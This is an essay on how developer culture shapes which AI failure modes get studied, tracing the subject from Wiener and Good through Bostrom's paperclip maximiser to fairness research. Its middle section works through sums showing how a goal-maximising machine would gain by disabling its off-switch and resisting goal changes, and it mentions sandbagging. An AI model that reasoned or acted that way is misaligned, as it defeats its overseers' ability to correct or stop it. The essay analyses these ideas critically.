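# How developer culture shapes which AI failure modes get anticipated and studied

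## What it means for a developer's culture to shape the risks it sees

AI developers cannot test a system for every harm it might cause, so they choose in advance which dangers to look for, and their choices differ. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it would begin to track harmful manipulation.

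Perhaps staff at the two companies weighed much the same evidence carefully and reached different conclusions. Or perhaps something about each company, such as whom it hires or what its researchers accept as proof, made the danger easier to see at one than at the other. Sociologists and anthropologists asked this sort of question about nuclear reactors, particle physics and air pollution long before anyone asked it about AI developers, and writers on AI now borrow their concepts.

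### Failure modes, threat models and developers

A failure mode is a specific way that an AI system or its use can go wrong. For example, a chatbot might invent a court case for a lawyer's brief. A model that helps a criminal write malware may be working exactly as built, in which case the failure is in how it is used. A threat model describes a path from a system or an actor to a harm, and people use it to decide what to test and guard against. In one OpenAI threat model, a person with only basic technical training gets enough help from an AI model to create a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI ties that path to a capability threshold and requires safeguards before it releases any model that crosses the threshold.

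A researcher can name a failure mode in a paragraph, but building a threat model around it takes experts, tests and a decision about what to do with the results. So a danger can be familiar to everyone in a field even though no test for it exists.

Developer culture means the shared beliefs, incentives, methods and career paths of the people who build AI and study its risks. "Developer" here covers company staff who train and release models, academic and non-profit researchers who study how models fail, and the funders who pay for that study. Funders are included because a grant can decide whether a research group exists. An engineer at OpenAI and a university researcher who studies discrimination in hiring software may share very little, so it is safer to think of several developer cultures, with people and money moving between them, than of one.

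### Four ideas from the study of science and risk

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. It introduces the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a group's shared vision of a desirable future reached through technology, which the group performs in public and builds into institutions. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and so had to be contained. In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development", with reactors as a means to national growth. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions explain why the two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

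The notes to *Containing the Atom* give examples of what "built into institutions" can mean. The South Korean constitution of 1972 gained an article on promoting science and technology for the sake of the national economy. In 1975, Korean law capped liability for a nuclear accident at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. The cap had risen to 50 billion won by 2001, still far below an American total of $10 billion. These figures prove little by themselves, because a poorer country might set a lower cap whatever its vision of the atom. The Korean vision did not hide the danger either, since the national newspapers ran articles on the safety of the country's own plants in the first week of April 1979, days after Three Mile Island. If the vision explains anything here, it explains what officials did about a danger that people could already see.

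An imaginary can also affect how people interpret a failure after it happens. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, describes the case of Hwang Woo-Suk, a South Korean scientist who fabricated stem-cell results. Even after he was exposed, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans in one poll wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce cloned human embryos. In Jasanoff and her colleagues' reading, the public fully understood the misconduct and judged it in light of a national ambition.

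Jasanoff later widened the concept from states to companies and other organised groups, and scholars have since applied it to AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies it to rival visions of AI risk, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies it to essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026), in a chapter written with Christian Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer, distinguishes imaginaries from "frames" because imaginaries come with money, infrastructure and policy. But the same chapter concedes that researchers' methods for observing imaginaries are vague and inconsistent. A claim that an imaginary led to a missed danger therefore needs to identify the budget line or rule through which it did so.

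An epistemic culture, a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, is the set of practices by which a research community decides what counts as knowledge and evidence. Knorr Cetina (1999), in *Epistemic Cultures*, compared high-energy physics with molecular biology after long observation of working laboratories. The physicists, at the European laboratory CERN, spent much of their effort on what they could not measure: background noise, the quirks of the detector, and the limits of their own apparatus. When an experiment failed, the molecular biologists seldom looked for the cause and instead varied the procedure until something worked. In a separate paper, Knorr Cetina suggested that nobody had written an ethnography of such differences because people assume that all experimental sciences share one empirical procedure, which any textbook can set out.

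Neither laboratory was careless. Each used a method that suited its material, but that method left its users well informed about some kinds of error and badly informed about others. The physicists' culture made them good at noticing certain mistakes, so "culture" here is not a polite word for bias, as it easily becomes in discussions of risk. Ethnographers have since applied the term to AI safety research.

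The boldest of the four claims comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They argued that no society can worry about every danger, so each focuses on those that help to defend its way of life. One example is the Lele, a people of what was then Zaire, among whom Douglas had done fieldwork. The Lele lived with fevers, tuberculosis and leprosy, yet worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they tended to blame on the misconduct of particular people, often powerful ones. The dangers were real, but that didn't explain why the Lele had singled out those and not the others. Douglas and Wildavsky then applied the argument to the United States of the 1970s. Members of egalitarian campaigning groups, who distrusted big institutions, focused on dangers that such institutions cause, such as nuclear power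 and industrial chemicals. People comfortable in hierarchies or markets worried more about war or a failing economy.

This cultural theory of risk has a well-known weakness. Other researchers turned the outlooks into questionnaire scales, and in the 1990s the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the scales accounted for only a small share, often less than a tenth, of the variation in how dangerous respondents rated things. Defenders such as the anthropologist Steve Rayner replied that the theory concerns institutions, and that the same person may think like a hierarchist at the office and like an egalitarian at a tenants' meeting. That is a fair answer, and a convenient one for studying AI developers, where the organisation is what matters. But if surveys of individuals cannot count against the theory, its supporters need to test it with observations of organisations that could.

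Undone science, the last of the four ideas, is useful research that nobody carries out because those with money and authority do not ask for it. In the 2010 article *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues treat such gaps as a "systematic nonproduction of knowledge" in which the state, industry and social movements all have a part. Gwen Ottinger, one of the article's co-authors, studied people living beside petrochemical plants in Louisiana who took their own air samples with cheap, bucket-like devices. The residents wanted to know about short bursts of pollution. Official standards used averages over much longer periods, so regulators had no agreed way to assess the samples and could disregard them.

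Another co-author, the sociologist David Hess, has linked the idea to activism more generally. His later book *Undone Science* examines movements that press for industrial change, and *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (Hess, 2022) looks at grassroots opposition to wireless electricity meters in the United States. The amount of research nobody has done is infinite, and most of it would be worthless, so the concept is useful only where somebody identifiable asked for the work, could say what it was for, and did not get it.

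### How culture could reach a list of risks

A developer's cultural beliefs and habits can affect its safety tests only through some mechanism, and four are plausible.

Recruitment is the simplest way a developer's culture shapes the risks it sees. A team of former virologists will think of many ways to misuse a model in biology, but probably fewer ways a welfare office could misuse it. If the team hires through friends, conferences and fellowships, its new hires will resemble the existing members, even if no one intends or notices this.

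Funding has an earlier effect, because it influences which researchers are available to recruit. A funder that cares about one class of failure pays for doctoral students, workshops and test sets in that area. Some years later the area has experts and tools, and a company that wants to test for those failures can use what already exists. A neglected area has neither, and people can start to see the neglect as a technical fact about the subject rather than a result of funding.

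What a developer counts as evidence is harder to see from outside, but OpenAI's 2025 framework states its criteria. The company fully tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about in that form with older tools), and instantaneous or irremediable. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can build or adopt a test that closely follows the potential for harm. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each criterion is reasonable, since a company can hardly set a threshold for something it cannot measure. But together they favour sudden catastrophes over harm that accumulates across millions of ordinary conversations. They also make the dangers that qualify depend partly on which tests already exist, and that depends on earlier funding. OpenAI placed some capabilities that fail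 the criteria on a second list for further research, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

An organisation's rewards also shape which risks it sees. Researchers are promoted for results their colleagues admire, and product teams for shipping on time, so a finding that delays a release may be awkward even if it is welcome in principle. The routes are difficult to separate in any single case. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) gathered reactions to the persuasion decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. A safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Etzioni's suspicion is about rewards, while the researcher's point is about evidence and may simply be correct.

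### The rival explanation

On the rival account, researchers study failures that have happened and failures that have not happened but would be terrible if they did, and culture has little influence on which ones they choose. Companies describe their own practice in roughly these terms. Flynn and colleagues, for example, write that Google DeepMind means to address risks in proportion to their severity. Some episodes also fit this account, such as OpenAI changing its rules after something went wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had begun to revise its framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. A month earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

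Suppose one danger has never occurred but has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, and another will certainly kill 5,000. The expected deaths are 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 for the first and 5,000 for the second. A researcher who weighs severity as well as probability can therefore consistently put the first danger ahead, and a critic who points to the 5,000 certain deaths has not shown that the researcher is prejudiced.

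If the 1 per cent is lowered to 0.1 per cent, the first danger comes to 1,000 expected deaths and the order reverses. The researcher can't check either figure against accident records, because no accident of that kind has happened. The estimate has to come from argument, analogy and the judgement of colleagues, so it very likely depends in part on who those colleagues are. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that experience with released models is informative about existing risks, but that new ones may call for safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". The rival explanation is therefore much stronger for failures that have already happened than for those supposed to have the highest stakes.

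A group may come to a belief for cultural reasons and still be right, so showing where a worry came from does not refute it. Both explanations are also flexible enough to fit almost any research agenda. An analyst can make an agenda look rational by choosing suitable probabilities, or parochial by choosing suitable cultural traits.

### What would tell the two apart

Comparison is the best way to identify culture's influence, which is why Jasanoff and colleagues studied countries that faced the same technologies. If similar organisations with similar systems and the same published evidence judge a risk differently, that evidence alone cannot explain the difference. Culture may not explain it either, because one company may have private test results, a product that exposes it to a particular danger, or a different regulator. Legal requirements can even make two documents from one company differ.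 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European rules, includes harmful manipulation among its risk categories, although the company's 2025 framework had left persuasion out. Agreement between organisations is harder still to interpret, because it may reflect compelling evidence or hiring from the same few places.

Another test compares research attention with recorded harm. If research followed observed failures, papers, grants and tests should increase in an area after incidents there, and areas with many injuries should not go unstudied for years. A mismatch would be evidence for the cultural explanation. However, the test applies only to present harms, because dangers that have not yet occurred have no record. It also depends on someone having recorded the harm. If regulators have no standard for measuring short bursts of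 pollution, for example, official figures will show no harm from them, and a lack of research will appear to match a lack of damage.

The most informative cases would be failures that developers missed despite a warning. Hindsight is the main hazard in judging these cases, so the warning must have been public before the failure, specific enough to act on, and available to people who could have acted. A fair count must also include false alarms. If critics issued a hundred warnings and one came true, developers who ignored them all may have had no way to identify the right one. The evidence that culture played a role is stronger if developers regularly heeded warnings from people like themselves and ignored equally specific ones from outsiders.

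## From the 1950s to 2014: defence laboratories, then philosophers and the goal-maximising machine

Many of the people who first wrote about dangerous computers had worked on weapons or codes, and they worried about machines that governments might soon build. By the 2000s, most writers on the subject were philosophers and self-taught enthusiasts who had no such machine to study. Some people in each group described the same failure, in which a machine pursues its stated goal too literally.

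### Wiener and the anti-aircraft gun

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) volunteered for American war research. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) describes how Wiener tried to build a device that would learn one pilot's habits from a radar track and predict the next move. Wiener could not question the pilot, so he treated pilot and plane as one mechanism that corrects its course towards a goal. The device never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead, but the work persuaded him that purpose is just this kind of self-correction, and that a machine can therefore have a purpose. He based cybernetics, his general theory of control and communication, on that idea.

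Wiener did this work for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that organised wartime science. After the atomic bombing of Japan, he wanted nothing more to do with such sponsors. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked for one of his wartime papers to use on guided missiles, Wiener refused publicly in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that the scientists who made the bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they trusted least. According to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he also cancelled a talk at an MIT symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it.

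Writers on AI now mostly quote a later lecture by Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). It began with checkers-playing machines that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The machines reviewed past games and changed the weight they gave to each feature of a position, and their designers could no longer say why a machine made a given move.

Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear missiles. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so the armed forces would have to use a war game. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might follow a strategy that scored well but destroyed the country. His more everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because the bottles can't be sold.

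Speed makes this worse, because a fast machine may finish before people learn of a mistake and can correct it. Wiener concluded that the operators had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal, *Science*, a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will, and that its conclusions follow from the program and data its makers supply. His argument doesn't really answer Wiener, whose bottle factory also does exactly what its makers told it to. But Samuel knew the technology better than almost anyone, and he thought Wiener's warning came from a misunderstanding of how it worked.

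The historian Ronald Kline has argued that Wiener's independence lost him acclaim that further military projects might have brought, and an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) describes him as sidelined while military money supported the field he had founded. Wiener's worries began before he gave up military money. Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books that Wiener had for years been coming to think his own technology dangerous, and that Hiroshima confirmed the belief.

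### Good and the intelligence explosion

Alan Turing raised the question of control in 1951, when he supposed that people might keep thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He expected people to feel humbled even so, but he did not ask whether the machine might interfere with the switch.

I. J. Good had been Turing's statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

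Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote Good's argument nearly always drop two parts of it. One is the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The other is a condition. Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper argues for building the machine soon and gives half a sentence to loss of control, which is what people now remember it for.

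Good spent 20 of his first 26 years after his doctorate outside universities, mostly in defence-related establishments (Zabell, 2023, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*). The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists these establishments as Britain's signals-intelligence agency, the Admiralty Research Laboratory and, from 1962 to 1964, the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States. By the time the paper appeared, he was at Oxford.

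Barrat suggests that Good, having seen computing machines help to win one war, might have hoped that a more intelligent machine would save people from the next. Good himself said, in an interview published in 1996, that the idea came from studying artificial neural networks after IBM asked him to assess an early one called the Perceptron. Perhaps the war made him optimistic about a mechanism he had taken from the networks, but he confirmed only the networks' influence.

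In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, Good wrote that "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper should probably read "extinction". He now thought that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines, and that people were lemmings. The argument for an intelligence explosion was the same as in 1965, but Good had changed his mind about a political question, whether governments would hold back.

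### Weizenbaum, Parnas and the missile shield

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered a different failure, one that could occur even when the machine worked correctly. In the mid-1960s, on a project funded by ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients.

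In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do certain jobs even if they could. He wrote that a judge or a therapist needs judgement formed by living a human life, and that calculation cannot replace it. He also feared that officials would hide behind programs that nobody fully understood, so that no one would have to answer for a decision. His examples came from the Vietnam War, when, he wrote, Pentagon computers had turned true reports of the secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones for government leaders to read. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, also with ARPA funding, called the book moralistic and incoherent.

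David Parnas, who had even closer ties to the military, made a narrower argument. He was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada and had long advised the US Naval Research Laboratory on software. In 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, offered him a place on an advisory panel at $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks and sent the office short essays arguing that nobody would be able to trust the system's software.

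Parnas argued that large programs become dependable because people use them, find the errors and fix them. He said the shield's programmers would not know how warheads and decoys would behave, since the enemy would decide that. The only realistic test would be a nuclear attack, and a battle lasting minutes would leave no time for repairs. Other members of the panel replied that a looser network of stations, each able to act alone, could tolerate faulty programs. The United States never built the shield as Reagan had proposed it, so no attack or full-scale test settled the dispute.

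Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility made similar arguments. It grew out of an electronic mailing list that staff at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto started in 1981. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's founders, had helped build the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded forerunner of the internet. The group feared that a computer error could start a nuclear war, and it opposed a 1983 Pentagon programme to develop AI for battle management.

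Wiener, Weizenbaum and Parnas criticised the funder that had paid for much of their training and their field, which suggests that money did not decide what researchers could see. All three were professors whose salaries did not depend on the next contract. Defence funding gave them the expertise, and a university post made it fairly safe to speak. A junior engineer at a missile contractor might have had the expertise without that security.

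### Mailing lists and two small institutes

The next group to take up the subject, the Extropians, had almost no connection with defence. They were a largely libertarian circle centred on California, and in the 1990s they ran an email list about transhumanism, a programme of improving on human nature through life extension, uploading minds to computers and other means. The contributors included Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces how Good's intelligence explosion became the "singularity" of the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Many people on the mailing lists looked forward to the singularity.

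Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a machine. Within a few years he concluded that it would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with support from a gift to the university by James Martin, a writer on computing. According to a profile in the Financial Times, Bostrom held that averting future catastrophes would benefit far more people than curing cancer or ending extreme poverty, and his institute ranked runaway AI as the top threat.

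Both institutes were tiny and depended on gifts from a few rich individuals, including the investor Peter Thiel in MIRI's case. AI companies ignored them, and large grants for the subject did not start until 2015. No existing system resembled the one they were worried about, so they could not run experiments on it. But philosophy and mathematics cost little, and researchers could study a failure that follows from a definition without experiments. These conditions probably helped to make one very abstract model of a machine the centre of their work.

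### How the maximiser goes wrong

The model is an agent that chooses among actions. For each action *a* it considers every possible outcome *o*, multiplies the probability of the outcome by its utility (a number for how good the outcome is), and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total, or expected utility. In 2003 Bostrom imagined such an agent with the job of making paperclips, so U is the number of paperclips that exist.

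Everything else then has zero weight. Suppose one plan yields 1,000,000 paperclips and leaves a river clean, while another yields 1,000,001 and poisons it. The second plan scores one point higher because the river does not affect the score. The agent is not hostile to anyone. In a short account of its aims, the Singularity Institute dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and said the danger was indifference, because people need scarce resources that an AI could also use.

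An agent with two factories can do anything it could do with one, and more, so its best available plan can only improve. The same goes for electricity, money and computing power. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that agents with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took special care. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

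Avoiding shutdown follows in the same way, and a small example makes the size of the incentive clear. A machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day and is due to run for 100 days. Its engineers will review it at the end of day 10, and there is a 40 per cent chance that they will switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected output is

0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 100,000 = 64,000.

Suppose it can spend the first day disabling the switch instead. There is a 10 per cent chance that the engineers notice at once and scrap it before it has made anything. Its expected output is then

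0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 99,000 = 89,100.

Disabling the switch scores much higher than leaving it alone, though nobody gave the machine a wish to survive. If the chance of getting caught is above about 35 per cent, however, leaving the switch alone scores higher. A weak machine, which is more likely to get caught, would therefore behave differently from a strong one with the same goal, and engineers who watched only the weak one would see nothing wrong.

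Designers could subtract points for touching the switch, but a fixed penalty fails once enough points are at stake. A penalty of 30,000 lowers the value of disabling the switch to 59,100, and the machine leaves it alone. But if the same machine is due to run for 1,000 days, leaving the switch alone is worth 604,000, while disabling it is worth 869,100 even after the penalty. Designers could instead award points for being switched off, but if they award too many, the machine scores highest by getting itself switched off.

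A modest goal doesn't entirely remove the problem either. If the machine gets full marks for making ten paperclips and nothing extra for more, it can still recount them and guard the pile to raise the probability that it really has made ten. But the gains soon become tiny, and any small penalty for using resources would outweigh them, so the modest version is much less alarming than the original.

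In the paperclip example, the machine values only paperclips, and control of the switch is a means to making them. Grba objects that software with a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but the derivation doesn't depend on its doing so. Grba also complains that Bostrom simply assumes superintelligence is possible, which is a little unfair because Bostrom's book has a whole chapter on how people might create it.

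The argument's first step is more open to challenge. It applies to a system that plans over long periods, can act on the world, and ranks outcomes by a single fixed score. A program that translates a sentence and stops doesn't fit this description. Whether systems that learn from data would come to fit it is an engineering question that the definition of expected utility can't settle.

### Where the rational agent came from

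The maximising agent came from economics and decision theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles follow a few consistency rules behaves as if maximising expected utility. After the war, analysts at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the US Air Force, applied game theory to nuclear strategy, and economists used the model for consumers and investors. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their standard AI textbook, first published in 1995, around the rational agent. Omohundro cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as his foundation, and Good had recommended maximising expected utility in a 1952 paper.

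The theorem puts no limit on what a person may value, so somebody who cares about rivers, friends and paperclips can satisfy every rule. The zero weights come from the further assumption that a designer writes down one thing and forgets the rest. The closest match in economics is the firm, which textbooks describe as maximising profit. Its accounts leave out harm it does not pay for, such as a poisoned river downstream.

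Wiener knew this theory and doubted that it described real machines. He accepted that it works for noughts and crosses, where a player can consider every possibility. But nobody can do that in checkers, war or business, and assuming a perfect opponent may even be bad policy. Nelson, for example, won sea battles by taking risks that made sense only because he knew how inexperienced the enemy was. Wiener's learning machine adjusted its policy to whatever had won before, without a complete ranking of outcomes or a perfect plan. It could still ruin its owner if winning was badly defined.

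### The maximiser as a portrait of the firm

In December 2017 two science fiction writers independently observed that the paperclip machine looked like a company. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already pursue market share in the same way, and that their owners had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He asked companies to behave better than the machines they feared, but did not ask them to give up capitalism.

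In a talk in Leipzig that month, Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs". They have their own goals, outlast their staff, and have existed for centuries, so he proposed using their history to forecast what AI would do. He did not offer the comparison as a diagnosis of the people who worried about AI.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). Alexander accepted that companies resemble the imagined machines, since both optimise for something narrower than what people care about. But he argued that this doesn't show the machines are impossible, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't show that engineers will never build a fusion plant. He also said that Chiang's kind of story about unconscious motives can be told about anybody, and offered a mock theory that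 Einstein imagined stars sucking up everything around them because star physicists suck up university budgets. A reader commenting on the post added that Chiang's comparison counts against AI risk only if capitalism is harmless, which is the opposite of what Chiang believes.

Alexander also disputed the history, saying that Bostrom was at Oxford and Yudkowsky, he thought, in Chicago when they worked out the theory, and that the technology billionaires came later. He is right that the billionaires did not invent the idea. But the Extropians were based in California, the Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, and Thiel's money helped keep the institute going, so Silicon Valley helped determine whether the idea would have full-time advocates.

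Wiener's paper is a problem for Chiang's argument. The bottle factory is essentially a paperclip maximiser, and Wiener described it 43 years before Bostrom's example, while refusing to work for industry or the military. According to Dyson, he thought free-market ideology was as destructive of human values as Marxism. His factory also fails by ignoring profit, and its owner is the victim. But Wiener worried about organisations as well as automatic machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he described bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood, which would give the wrong answers if people asked them the wrong questions.

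Chiang later made the point more generally, saying in an interview that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes the remark. By the time of the interview, he had also challenged Good's intelligence explosion directly, in a *New Yorker* essay that questioned whether a program could keep designing better versions of itself. That argument is about machines, and its soundness doesn't depend on whether people in Silicon Valley are greedy.

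### The TESCREAL thesis

A 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traces the origins of these ideas in more detail. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on discriminatory AI, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the community the two criticise. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), rationalism (here meaning the online community around Yudkowsky), effective altruism, and longtermism (which gives great weight to the people of the far future).

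Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share members, funders and ideals, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. On their account, the race to build a general AI and the fear that it will kill everyone belong to the same tradition, and both draw attention away from the people existing systems harm. They would rather developers built systems for defined tasks, which engineers can specify and test. Parnas had asked for much the same in missile software, but he did not offer a theory about the people who wanted it.

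The sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier version of the thesis in 2023. They called it a conspiracy theory that merges people who disagree about politics, ethics and whether to build the technology at all. The bundle includes both people who want general AI as soon as possible and people who want to forbid it, so belonging to it predicts little about a person's views on AI policy. For example, Goertzel (2015) summarises Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, as favouring heavy regulation and perhaps confining advanced AI to a small set of government-approved researchers, which no AI entrepreneur had an obvious commercial reason to want.

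The lineage also does not affect the arithmetic. In the shutdown example, the second sum is larger than the first regardless of who does the calculation or what Huxley believed. Someone who doubts the conclusion has to show that real systems will not be maximisers of this kind, or that their makers can write a better utility function.

The thesis does help explain the field's emphasis. Grba points to Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and any permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential. By that definition, a peaceful and fair society that stopped developing technology would count as a catastrophe in the same class as a nuclear holocaust. The definition depends on a prior belief about what the future is for, which nobody would get from accident records or from Wiener's worries about missiles. Through the definition, that belief influenced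 which problems the field chose.

Wiener's case helps to separate the two questions, although it is not fully independent evidence. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the outlook of today's AI safety community to cybernetics as well as to transhumanism, so the community may have inherited some of its agreement with Wiener. But Wiener had no transhumanist programme and did not expect a glorious future. He came to the problem of the misstated goal through gun-aiming systems and checkers, so the fear can evidently arise without the TESCREAL beliefs. He also wrote at length about other dangers, including workers having to compete with automatic machinery and the military controlling research in secret. Weizenbaum worried about officials using a program to escape blame. The paperclip model leaves out these concerns, since it contains one agent and one score, with no employer or government.

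The gap was still there decades later. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for articles on AI and existential risk, screened 188 and read 81 closely. They found many comparisons between human and machine intelligence, but little about infrastructure, the power of large technology companies or politics. Their sample leaves out the books and blog posts where much of the debate took place, and the three reviewers plainly disliked the genre. Even so, peer-reviewed journals are where one would expect political scientists and sociologists to have joined the debate, and few had.

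## 2014 to 2020: two research communities form around two kinds of failure

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and computer scientists held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Over the next six years, research communities grew around AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics researchers studied discrimination and other harms from software that courts, police forces and hospitals were already using. AI safety researchers studied how programs that learn by trial and error might end up doing something their designers did not want. Unlike the philosophers of the previous decade, both groups had real systems to test.

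### Harm from systems already in use

Many American judges and probation officers use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. One of the most popular products is Northpointe's COMPAS, which turns the answers to 137 questions into a score from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, checked the scores against what defendants did next. They used Florida's open-records law to get two years of scores from the Broward County sheriff, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for new offences within two years.

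Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had given a medium or high risk score to 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe disputed the analysis but declined to share its exact calculations, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. The company mainly argued that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63 per cent of Black defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants with such scores.

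Both sides could be right because the two groups had different rates of reoffending. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *V* the share of people flagged as risky who go on to reoffend, and *T* the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags is then

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*

In ProPublica's sample *p* was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, which makes the first factor 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If white defendants had had the same *V* and *T* as Black defendants, their *F* would still have been 27 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship later in 2016. It means that an imperfect score can't be equal in every respect for groups that reoffend at different rates, so somebody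 has to decide which kind of equality matters.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested face-analysis software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to other businesses. The software guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned people. In one that an American government agency had designed to be geographically diverse, nearly 80 per cent of the people had lighter skin. So Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. The software made these errors, in per cent:

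| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
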